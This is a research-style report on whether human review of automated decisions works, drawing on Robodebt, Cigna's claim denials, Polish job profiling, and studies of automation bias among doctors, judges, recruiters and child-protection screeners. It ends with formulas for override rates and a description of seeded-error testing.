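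The figure of 0.58 per cent also understates how much counsellors influenced the results. The software listed 22 possible answers to the question of what made it difficult to find work, and homelessness was not among them. Some counsellors entered "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score. A counsellor could therefore determine the outcome through the answers, without typing a justification or seeing a warning. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, so these choices were harder to challenge than an open override.

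The ministry wanted a uniform and supposedly objective system to replace one that critics considered arbitrary, in which different offices treated similar people differently. Every override made the results less uniform, so the ministry did not much want counsellors to use their power to override the system. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, rather than the government, had to determine which data the scoring system used, and the government then decided to abolish the system. By then, 44 per cent of job centres had said in an official evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work.

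When an algorithm set school grades in England in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The exam regulator, Ofqual, had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not alter how the algorithm was applied. Unlike the Polish counsellors, who had a power that was hard to use, the advisers had none, so more time or better training would not have changed the grades.

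### Removing the reviewer to meet a savings target

The Australian government removed most human checking from its Robodebt scheme because it could not otherwise save as much money as planned. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) described how this happened, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post, reproduces much of the Commission's overview.

Before the scheme, the Department of Human Services compared the income welfare recipients declared with the income employers reported to the tax office. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies that were most likely to involve overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not resolve the matter, the officer required more detailed pay records from the employer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation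 and public administration* (2017) also describes a person taking part in every investigation.

In its 2015 budget, the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly by recovering overpayments. It planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three past years. At 20,000 files a year, the old reviews would have taken about 43 years. The commission found that reducing human involvement, and preferably eliminating it, was critical to the savings.

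Under the new process, recipients got a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the averages. This was wrong because the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, and it was much the same mistake as Michigan's. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters and told its compliance officers to direct people to the website.

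Accounts of Robodebt disagree about how much human review there was, perhaps partly because the amount changed. In 2015 the department ran a pilot and then a manual version, in which staff handled cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. They no longer routinely asked the employer, which was the most useful check. The online phase, fully launched in September 2016, removed the staff as well. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that this phase involved "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them.

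The department had once reviewed 20,000 files a year. It was soon sending out 20,000 notices a week and leaving the recipients to check the figures. Some of them had to find payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. In the pilots, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, so the department could have expected that nobody would check the figures in most cases. By late January 2017, it had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online phase. According to Information Age, 526,000 people received debt notices over the life of the scheme.

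Officials defended the scheme by saying that recipients had a chance to correct the data. In 2017, in-house legal advice supported averaging "as a last resort" when someone had not used that chance, although the same department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Senior officials told the Ombudsman that the chance to correct the data had been added since the 2014 warning and had resolved the problem. The commission found this untrue, because the proposal had included that chance from the beginning.

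The commission's account of what officials knew and why they removed the checks is strong evidence, because it traces the decisions through briefings, legal advice and Cabinet papers. It can't show how many of the wrong debts a compliance officer would have stopped. The old reviews covered only the most suspicious files, and nobody knows how well the same officers would have reviewed hundreds of thousands of less suspicious ones.

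### The moral crumple zone

When a decision goes wrong after a token review, a person is still on record as having made it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the human protects the system and the people responsible for it by taking the blame.

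One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed, and they made matters worse by acting on that belief. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that in both cases the design of the system made these mistakes likely, but the people at the controls got most of the blame.

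At the hypothetical benefits agency, the log would show which reviewer approved a wrong notice, but not which manager gave five people 2,000 drafts a day. Similarly, the Cigna letters carried the signature of a medical director who had probably not written the PxDx list. But the idea fits the Cigna doctors less well than the agency's reviewers, because the doctors could have refused to sign. Many states expected a doctor to examine the records before an insurer denied a claim on medical grounds, and these doctors signed without doing so. A director who refused might have lost the job, which would be a reason for sympathy, but the director still had a choice.

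Fear of blame also changes what reviewers do beforehand. The EDPS observes that operators may hesitate to override a system because its recommendation might later prove correct. Reviewers can blame the software if they accept a bad recommendation, but they have no such excuse if they reject a good one. Making them personally liable for errors could therefore lead to more rubber-stamping if managers treat a mistaken override as worse than a mistaken approval. The Polish counsellors seem to have feared something like this.

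Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues more generally that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies expect of them. He says the policies then give a false sense of security and let agencies and software suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. The cases here support his second claim better than his first. Australia's compliance officers also started with a mismatch found by a computer, but they could question the recipient, demand the employer's records and conclude that there was no debt. Nobody seems to have measured their accuracy, so they don't refute Green, but their work was plainly more than a formality until the government redesigned it.

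### Who gains, and did anyone intend it?

The organisation usually gains the most from nominal review. It saves wages and may also avoid other duties where the law exempts decisions that involve a human. Muney thought that PxDx had saved Cigna billions of dollars, and argued that everyone benefits when insurers do not pay for unnecessary care. That may be true, but only if the denials are right, and a 1.2-second review provides no evidence that they are.

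Reviewers can also benefit from nominal review. A hiring manager gets a shortlist without reading 400 applications, and a caseworker who clicks "accept" doesn't have to write an explanation. This may be why nominal review can last so long. Some reviewers dislike it, as two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica, but it rarely causes an immediate problem for anyone inside the organisation. The people it harms are outside and often don't know how the decision was made.

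Human review can become a formality without anyone planning it. Most of the employers in the ICO's study seem to have written a sensible procedure in good faith and assumed that busy managers would follow it. The Polish ministry doesn't seem to have intended a sham either. It wanted uniform results but also wanted counsellors to have the final say, which its software then made difficult.

At Cigna, by contrast, the lack of review was part of the design, if Muney's account is correct. Some executives wondered whether the quick denials satisfied the law, and one who helped conceive the programme said the legal department had approved it. This makes it harder to say that the company set out to deceive anyone, though a patient who received a doctor's signed letter about medical necessity would naturally have assumed the doctor had looked at the case. The evidence of concealment is clearest for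 Robodebt. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. This concealed the method of calculation, and therefore the need for new legislation, but did not involve a false claim that a reviewer would read each file.

When review declines gradually, it leaves fewer documents. Suppose the benefits agency originally produced 200 draft notices a day, which gave its five reviewers about 11 minutes for each one, enough to open the file and perhaps telephone an employer. The agency then adds more employers' records to the software, lowers the score that triggers a notice, and extends the checks to past years. Each change brings a few hundred more drafts, until there are 2,000 a day and just over a minute for each. Managers never decided to stop reviewing cases, and the notice still has the line at its foot,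 which was true when it was written.

Plans from before the launch are the best evidence of whether review was a formality from the start or became one later. If the expected savings are possible only when nobody opens a file, the planners either intended a formality or failed to do the arithmetic. If the original staffing allowed for proper review and the caseload grew later, decline is the likelier explanation. That decline is no longer innocent once managers have seen the figures and carry on. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, ministers could no longer claim ignorance after December 2016, when newspapers reported many wrong debts and the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the responsible minister about the errors that income averaging produced. The royal commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. Ministers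 instead insisted that the system had not changed, and kept it running for years.

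## Do human reviewers catch errors and improve decisions?

Researchers have tested how well doctors, recruiters, judges and social workers check automated systems when they have time to try. The Robodebt and Cigna cases don't show this, because Robodebt's managers removed their reviewers and Cigna's doctors, by ProPublica's account, signed denials without opening the files. The test results vary a good deal, partly because catching a system's errors is different from improving decisions overall. A radiologist with good software may find more cancers than before and still overlook most of the software's mistakes.

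### Why checking a machine is hard

Automation bias leads people to follow a wrong output (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues studied both in flight simulations in the 1990s. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, they argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or to work through all the evidence they have.

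The bias may not be specific to advice from machines. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice but believed it came from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. If that holds in other settings, some of what looks like trust in computers is a tendency to defer to advice from any source.

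Sustaining attention is a separate problem. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this vigilance decline, and it affects even people who are trying hard. Each reviewer at the benefits agency sees 400 drafts a day. If 1 per cent are wrong, the reviewer has to notice four bad drafts among 396 good ones.

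In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Operators who seldom run the process by hand lose their skill, yet they need more skill than before because only the abnormal situations reach them. And if an organisation installs a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the person has no good way to check its decisions as it makes them.

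Some recent evidence suggests that people can lose skill after they start working with AI. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to spot adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. Different patients or seasonal changes could also explain the drop, so Sánchez treats it as an early signal. Reviewers hired after an agency installs decision software may never acquire the relevant skill.

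### Two standards of success

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, suggest that human oversight could count as successful if people working with a system do better than the system alone, or if they do at least as well as they would without it. A stricter version of the second criterion requires people to make better decisions with the system than without it.

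A person reviewing a system's output can make better decisions than a person working alone, but worse decisions than the system would make without review. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a reviewer working without it would be right in 75. When the reviewer sees the system's output, they correct five of its ten errors but also change 12 of its correct outputs, which leaves 83 right. That is better than the reviewer would have done alone, but the organisation would have made fewer mistakes without the reviewer.

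*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made more accurate predictions than people who did not. Even with the recommendations, people were significantly less accurate than the algorithm.

The right comparison depends on what the organisation would do otherwise. A hospital deciding whether to buy software should compare its doctors' decisions with and without it. An agency that already has the software and is deciding whether to pay for human review should check whether reviewers improve on the system's decisions. Reviewers who don't improve accuracy may still be worth having for other reasons, such as giving claimants a hearing.

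### An AI that stopped working

Schlicker and colleagues tested what happens when a reliable system goes wrong. They asked 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests. It was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. As an extra clue, the picture of the sound wave in those last ten cases came from a different recording.

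Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. At the start they were less accurate than the AI alone. Later they were more accurate than the failing AI but less accurate than people working without it. There were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so a score of 58 per cent means participants accepted 42 per cent of its wrong answers.

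After the experiment, six participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the figure rose to 37.5 per cent.

Half the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. Researchers have proposed this method, called cognitive forcing, to keep people thinking for themselves. In the last block this group scored 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65 per cent. With 24 people in each group, that gap is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, but the experiment showed no sign of the expected benefit.

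The answers that the cognitive forcing group gave before seeing the AI's output help explain the result. These answers did not become less accurate, so participants had often reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

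The experiment was harder than real work in some ways and easier in others. Few real systems fall from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases, and the participants had no patient to examine. But they also had no patients waiting, could replay each recording as often as they liked, and used a system that failed more obviously than most.

Seeing the results of a decision may not correct the problem either. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which an AI wrongly labelled some patients with a fictitious disease as highly sensitive to a treatment and the rest as not. In one experiment, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it more effective in the patients labelled sensitive. In the other, the treatment had no effect on anyone, and the doctors did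 not notice.

### Wrong advice in medicine

The best-known figures on automation bias come from a 2023 study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram they saw a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

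| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating in more than half of these cases. In a smaller study of errors of omission, ten British breast-screening readers found 39 per cent of the cancers that an AI had failed to mark, compared with 71 per cent when they read the same images without the AI.

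The largest trial of AI-assisted screening found a benefit, despite the danger these numbers suggest. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual method, and had 44 per cent fewer images to read. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support.

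The two sets of results are compatible. The 2023 study shows how radiologists respond to a wrong suggestion. It deliberately made three in ten of the AI's suggestions wrong, a far higher share than in any system in clinical use. MASAI shows the average result when wrong suggestions are rare. Radiologists could follow most of the AI's mistakes and still find more cancers overall if the AI helps often enough. But a woman whose cancer the AI misses might have been better off screened without AI.

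The average benefit has been harder to find with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of written cases and let half of the doctors use GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors using it had access to better answers than their own but did not use them. The trial did not establish whether they asked poor questions, stuck to their first ideas or rejected correct suggestions.

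*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial with GPT-4 found a modest improvement in decisions about patient care. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much stronger, so it is harder for a doctor to improve on what the model would decide alone. Stronger models also make fewer errors, and reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare.

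AI errors can mislead even doctors trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six cases and could choose whether to consult a language model. Half of them got a model with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the rest. All the doctors had taken the course, so the study doesn't show how they would have done without it.

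Reviewers of debt claims did better. A court may enter a default judgment against someone who never responds to a lawsuit, and someone has to check that the creditor's documents support the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that an assistant that cited its evidence raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, cut the time spent on each requirement by more than a quarter, and reduced errors about the balance owed by 62 per cent. The benefits agency's work is similar, since many of its claimants will not reply either.

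Sánchez offers a possible explanation for why software helps with some tasks and not others. In breast screening, the AI marks a spot on an image, and the radiologist can check it by looking there. The debt assistant's citations similarly let a reviewer check its work by looking at a document. But a language model's diagnosis is a conclusion, which takes nearly as much reasoning to check as to reach. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a draft notice that states a sum is a poor aid to a reviewer, who cannot check the sum without redoing the case.

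### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Lawmakers also expect human reviewers to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission, tested this in 2023 with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one person from each of 12 pairs of real people. The recruiters' pay depended on how many sums the person they "hired" had solved earlier, and the bankers' pay on how much money their "borrower" had returned in an earlier investment game.

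About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but they were as likely to follow it as the second group was to follow the fair AI.

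The professionals tended to favour women when they decided without AI. They showed no such preference when they used the fair AI, and they tended to favour men when they used the generic one. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

But the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and on average those who had an AI earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the researchers had trained it on the same pool of applicants.

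People could distrust the AI and still absorb its bias because it pushed all of them in the same direction, and a group's choices can shift from favouring women to favouring men if a small share of its members change their minds.

In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, participants agreed much more closely with the software. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports on 528 people recruited online, who had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, which let the researchers discard answers from people who were not paying attention.

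People chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. For high-status jobs, participants favoured white candidates about 90 per cent of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates, and about 9 per cent of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI was moderately biased, to resemble the racial preferences of real language models, participants' choices closely matched its recommendations. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices.

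These participants were not professional recruiters and had nothing at stake. The qualified candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting the AI's suggestion, and no single choice was a mistake. The discrimination appeared only in the pattern across hundreds of choices, which no participant could see.

The Commission's professionals saw a grade for each of six characteristics, had their own preferences, and had a financial stake in the outcome. The Washington participants had four minutes and few reasons to prefer one candidate. Any of these differences could explain why the professionals mostly relied on their own judgment while the Washington participants mostly followed the AI.

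### Judges, and the outcomes nobody sees

In experiments, researchers know the correct answers, but a real decision often prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. If a judge releases a defendant on bail, the court finds out whether the person commits a crime or fails to return, but it can't learn what a detained defendant would have done. Researchers call this the selective outcomes or selective labels problem. The benefits agency has it too, because nobody investigates a claimant after the reviewer rejects the notice.

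In an invented example, a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released (20 per cent) misbehave. An algorithm would also have released 70. Sixty of them were released by the judge too, and nine of those misbehaved. The judge detained the other ten, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. If none of the ten would have misbehaved, the algorithm's rate is nine in 70 (13 per cent), lower than the judge's. If all ten would have, its rate is 19 in 70 (27 per cent), higher than the judge's.

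*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates how much misconduct there would be if a judge released every low-scoring defendant. It studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. Judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release more of them. The paper compares misconduct among low-scoring defendants under stricter and more lenient judges, then uses the difference to project the result for a judge who releases them all.

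They then compared each judge's misconduct rate with the algorithm's rate at the same share of defendants released:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate

A positive difference means that the judge's departures from the algorithm made the decisions less accurate. The comparison holds the release rate fixed so that a lenient judge doesn't look less accurate merely for releasing more people.

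Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, about 15 per cent above the mean. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides no better than random ones. These results depend heavily on the projection. Without it, the researchers could say only that between 0 and 98 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

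The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so their override rates would not have identified them. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while out on bail. But *Man and machine* counts 62 judges in the study, so the findings about the better judges are based on about six people.

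Earlier work had led researchers to expect results like these. In 2017 Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm trained on bail data could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer without more crime, according to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*

By contrast, in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge's decisions were better than the automated recommendations alone would have been, mostly because the recommendations would have imposed cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses nearly 1,900 first hearings from the trial. In a random half of them, the judge saw risk scores and a recommendation for or against cash bail. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it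 in just over 30 per cent of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not make the decisions more accurate.

Human discretion improved on the system in Wisconsin but mostly did not in the mid-Atlantic city. The Wisconsin judge may be good at the job, as a few judges in the other city were. The studies also define success differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues count unnecessary cash bail as an error, so they penalise a tool for being too harsh. Angelova and colleagues compare judge and algorithm at the same release rate, so they measure only which ranks defendants better, not which is harsher.

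### Why judges follow a recommendation

Judges may follow or ignore a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright argues that these recommendations make leniency less risky for judges, who can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

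Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova and colleagues report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a contested election, then returned to their usual practice afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did little to improve safety.

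Judges' discretion to depart from a risk tool's recommendations can also do both good and harm. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) recounts that Virginia judges who used a risk tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. Following the tool would also have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges often did not follow it. In Kentucky, judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial disparities grew. Judges there adjusted to the tool at first but later drifted back to their old habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so a study that ended soon after launch would have overstated the tool's effect.

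### Child protection workers

The most encouraging field evidence comes from child abuse call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to display some scores wrongly. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the screeners did use the tool but were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They were probably able to do this because they could also see the allegation and the family's records.

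The fault happened to help the researchers, because they could later recalculate the correct scores and see which outputs had been wrong. Almost no field study has this information.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another US county, covering 4,681 cases. Teams of about five workers met each morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that used past records to predict whether the child would end up in foster care. The teams did not have to consult the score, but they did in at least 73 per cent of these decisions.

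Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose cases came with a score than among those in the control group. The teams investigated no more families than before, but they chose different ones. Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure harm. These records exist whether or not anyone investigated the family, so the study largely avoids the selective outcomes problem.

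The teams with the score investigated no more high-scoring children than the control group did, so simply following the score does not explain this result. Their notes suggest that they no longer had to search through a family's history and focused instead on what had changed. The gains were largest in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have done. This estimate is less certain because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a comparison group in which the algorithm made the decisions.

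Teams that had the score also investigated low-risk Black children less often, with no detectable rise in harm, but Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample.

| Study | Better than the system alone? | Better than the unaided person? |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting risk** (Green and Chen) | No | Yes |
| **Heart sounds** (Schlicker and colleagues) | Only once the AI was failing | Worse once the AI was failing |
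| **Diagnosis with GPT-4** (Goh and colleagues) | No | No clear difference |
| **Hiring and lending** (Gaudeul and colleagues) | No | No |
| **Breast screening** (MASAI) | Not tested | Yes |
| **Bail in Wisconsin** (Ben-Michael and colleagues) | Yes | No clear difference |
| **Bail in a mid-Atlantic city** (Angelova and colleagues) | One judge in ten | Not tested |
| **Child protection** (Grimon and Mills) | Yes, by estimate | Yes |

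Only the child protection teams meet both standards. They knew things that the score did not reflect, above all what the caller had just said, and they discussed each case with colleagues. The doctors in the heart-sound and GPT-4 experiments had the same material as the AI and little to add to it. Extra information is not enough, because all the bail judges had some and most of them used it badly. But a reviewer without any can improve decisions only by doing the same task better than the system. A reviewer at the benefits agency who reads only the score, the sum and the draft is in that position, but can get more information by telephoning the employer.

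The child protection workers also started from a score and made the decision themselves, whereas the agency's reviewers start from a finished notice. None of the studies in the table tests whether people would do as well if they were asked to approve a decision the software had already made.

### Where laboratory and field results agree or clash

In both settings, most people neither obey a system nor ignore it. In the *Man and machine* trial, judges who saw recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7 per cent of cases. The figures measure different things, since a judge can agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it.

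People who use a failing system are slow to notice, both in the laboratory and in hospitals. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that hospitals had been using it routinely without anyone recognising how poorly it performed. Doctors see one alert at a time and can learn little about the program's overall accuracy from a single false alarm.

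The studies disagree most clearly on how often people accept wrong outputs. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of electrocardiograms from ordinary care, in which doctors accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in about a quarter of cases. Some of those patients got drugs they did not need, but the mammogram readers accepted wrong outputs far more often. The setting may explain the difference, since doctors on a ward can examine the patient and order another test, but reading a heart trace may also be easier than rating a mammogram.

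*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot took real patients' histories before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's report, so the doctors seem unlikely to have copied from it. But this doesn't show that they would have caught its errors, because doctors who ignored the reports could have written the same notes as doctors who checked them carefully.

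*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. Researchers have good reason to do this, because they need to know the right answers. Planting many errors gives them enough cases to count, but it also makes the system too unreliable for anyone to buy. Field studies examine realistic systems, but researchers seldom know which outputs were wrong. Unless some outputs are known to be wrong, as with Allegheny County's faulty scores, an agency can count how often its reviewers change a notice but can't tell how often they should have.

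## How can a review step be designed and tested?

Before an organisation tests whether its reviewers catch errors, it can work out whether they have time to look for them. In the benefits agency example, five reviewers share 2,000 draft notices a day. If each has six hours for casework after breaks, meetings and training, together they have 30 hours, or 54 seconds per notice.

A proper review means opening the claimant's file, comparing the employer's figures with the claimant's own, and sometimes telephoning one of them. Suppose this takes ten minutes on average and each reviewer spends six hours a day on it. The five reviewers can then deal with 180 of the 2,000 daily notices, or 9 per cent, and reviewing them all would take 56 people. The earlier estimate of 67 people allowed 15 minutes per notice and a full 7.5-hour day. Because the estimate depends so much on these assumptions, the agency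 should time a few dozen careful reviews before it settles on a number.

An average review time can also mislead the people who plan the work. If nine notices in ten take five minutes to review and the tenth takes 55, the average is ten minutes, but a manager who holds reviewers to ten minutes per case will cut short the cases that most need a person. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives no ideal time per case because the right amount depends on the decision.

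### The override rate

Giving reviewers enough time makes real review possible but doesn't show that it happens. The override rate is an obvious measure. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, lists it as a possible indicator. The final Dutch guidance of July 2025 does too, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

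Three quantities determine the override rate. Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. The override rate o is then:

o = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Suppose the agency sends 2,000 notices a day and 100 of them, or 5 per cent, are wrong. Its reviewers catch 30 per cent of the wrong notices and wrongly change 1 per cent of the 1,900 correct ones. They stop 30 wrong notices and change 19 correct ones, which makes 49 overrides, and the other 70 wrong notices go out. The agency would also record 49 overrides if its software made only 30 errors a day and the reviewers caught all of them but still wrongly changed 19 correct notices.

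| | Reviewers catch 30% of errors | Reviewers catch every error |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong notices among 2,000** | 100 | 30 |
| **Wrong notices caught** | 30 | 30 |
| **Correct notices wrongly changed** | 19 | 19 |
| **Overrides** | 49 | 49 |
| **Wrong notices sent** | 70 | 0 |

According to the EDPS, auditors of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. This figure alone does not show whether the officers were deferring to the system or whether the system was right about 95 per cent of the time.

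An agency can also use the formula to work out whether review is worthwhile. In the office that catches 30 per cent of errors, the reviewers remove 30 mistakes a day and add 19, so five people's work reduces the total by only 11. If a software update brought the error rate below about 3.2 per cent, the same reviewers would add more mistakes than they removed. These figures give both kinds of mistake equal weight, but a wrong notice is worse because it takes money from someone who may need it for rent, while a wrongly cancelled notice loses the agency money it is owed. If the agency considers a wrong notice five times as bad, review remains worthwhile until the error rate falls to about 0.7 per cent.

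*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. In signal detection theory, how well people can tell wrong outputs from right ones is separate from how readily they act on a suspicion. In the simplest version of the theory, reviewers who catch 30 per cent of errors and wrongly change 1 per cent of correct notices could catch about 70 per cent of errors by becoming more suspicious. They would also wrongly change about 10 per cent of correct notices, or 190 a day, and would be no better at telling errors from correct notices. A manager who looks only at d, the share of errors caught, could mistake this for an improvement.

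### Seeded errors

The agency can estimate d by putting notices it knows to be wrong into the queue. The EDPS describes a similar method, Threat Image Projection, already used with security screeners who check X-ray images. It inserts realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable moments and then tells the screener whether they spotted them.

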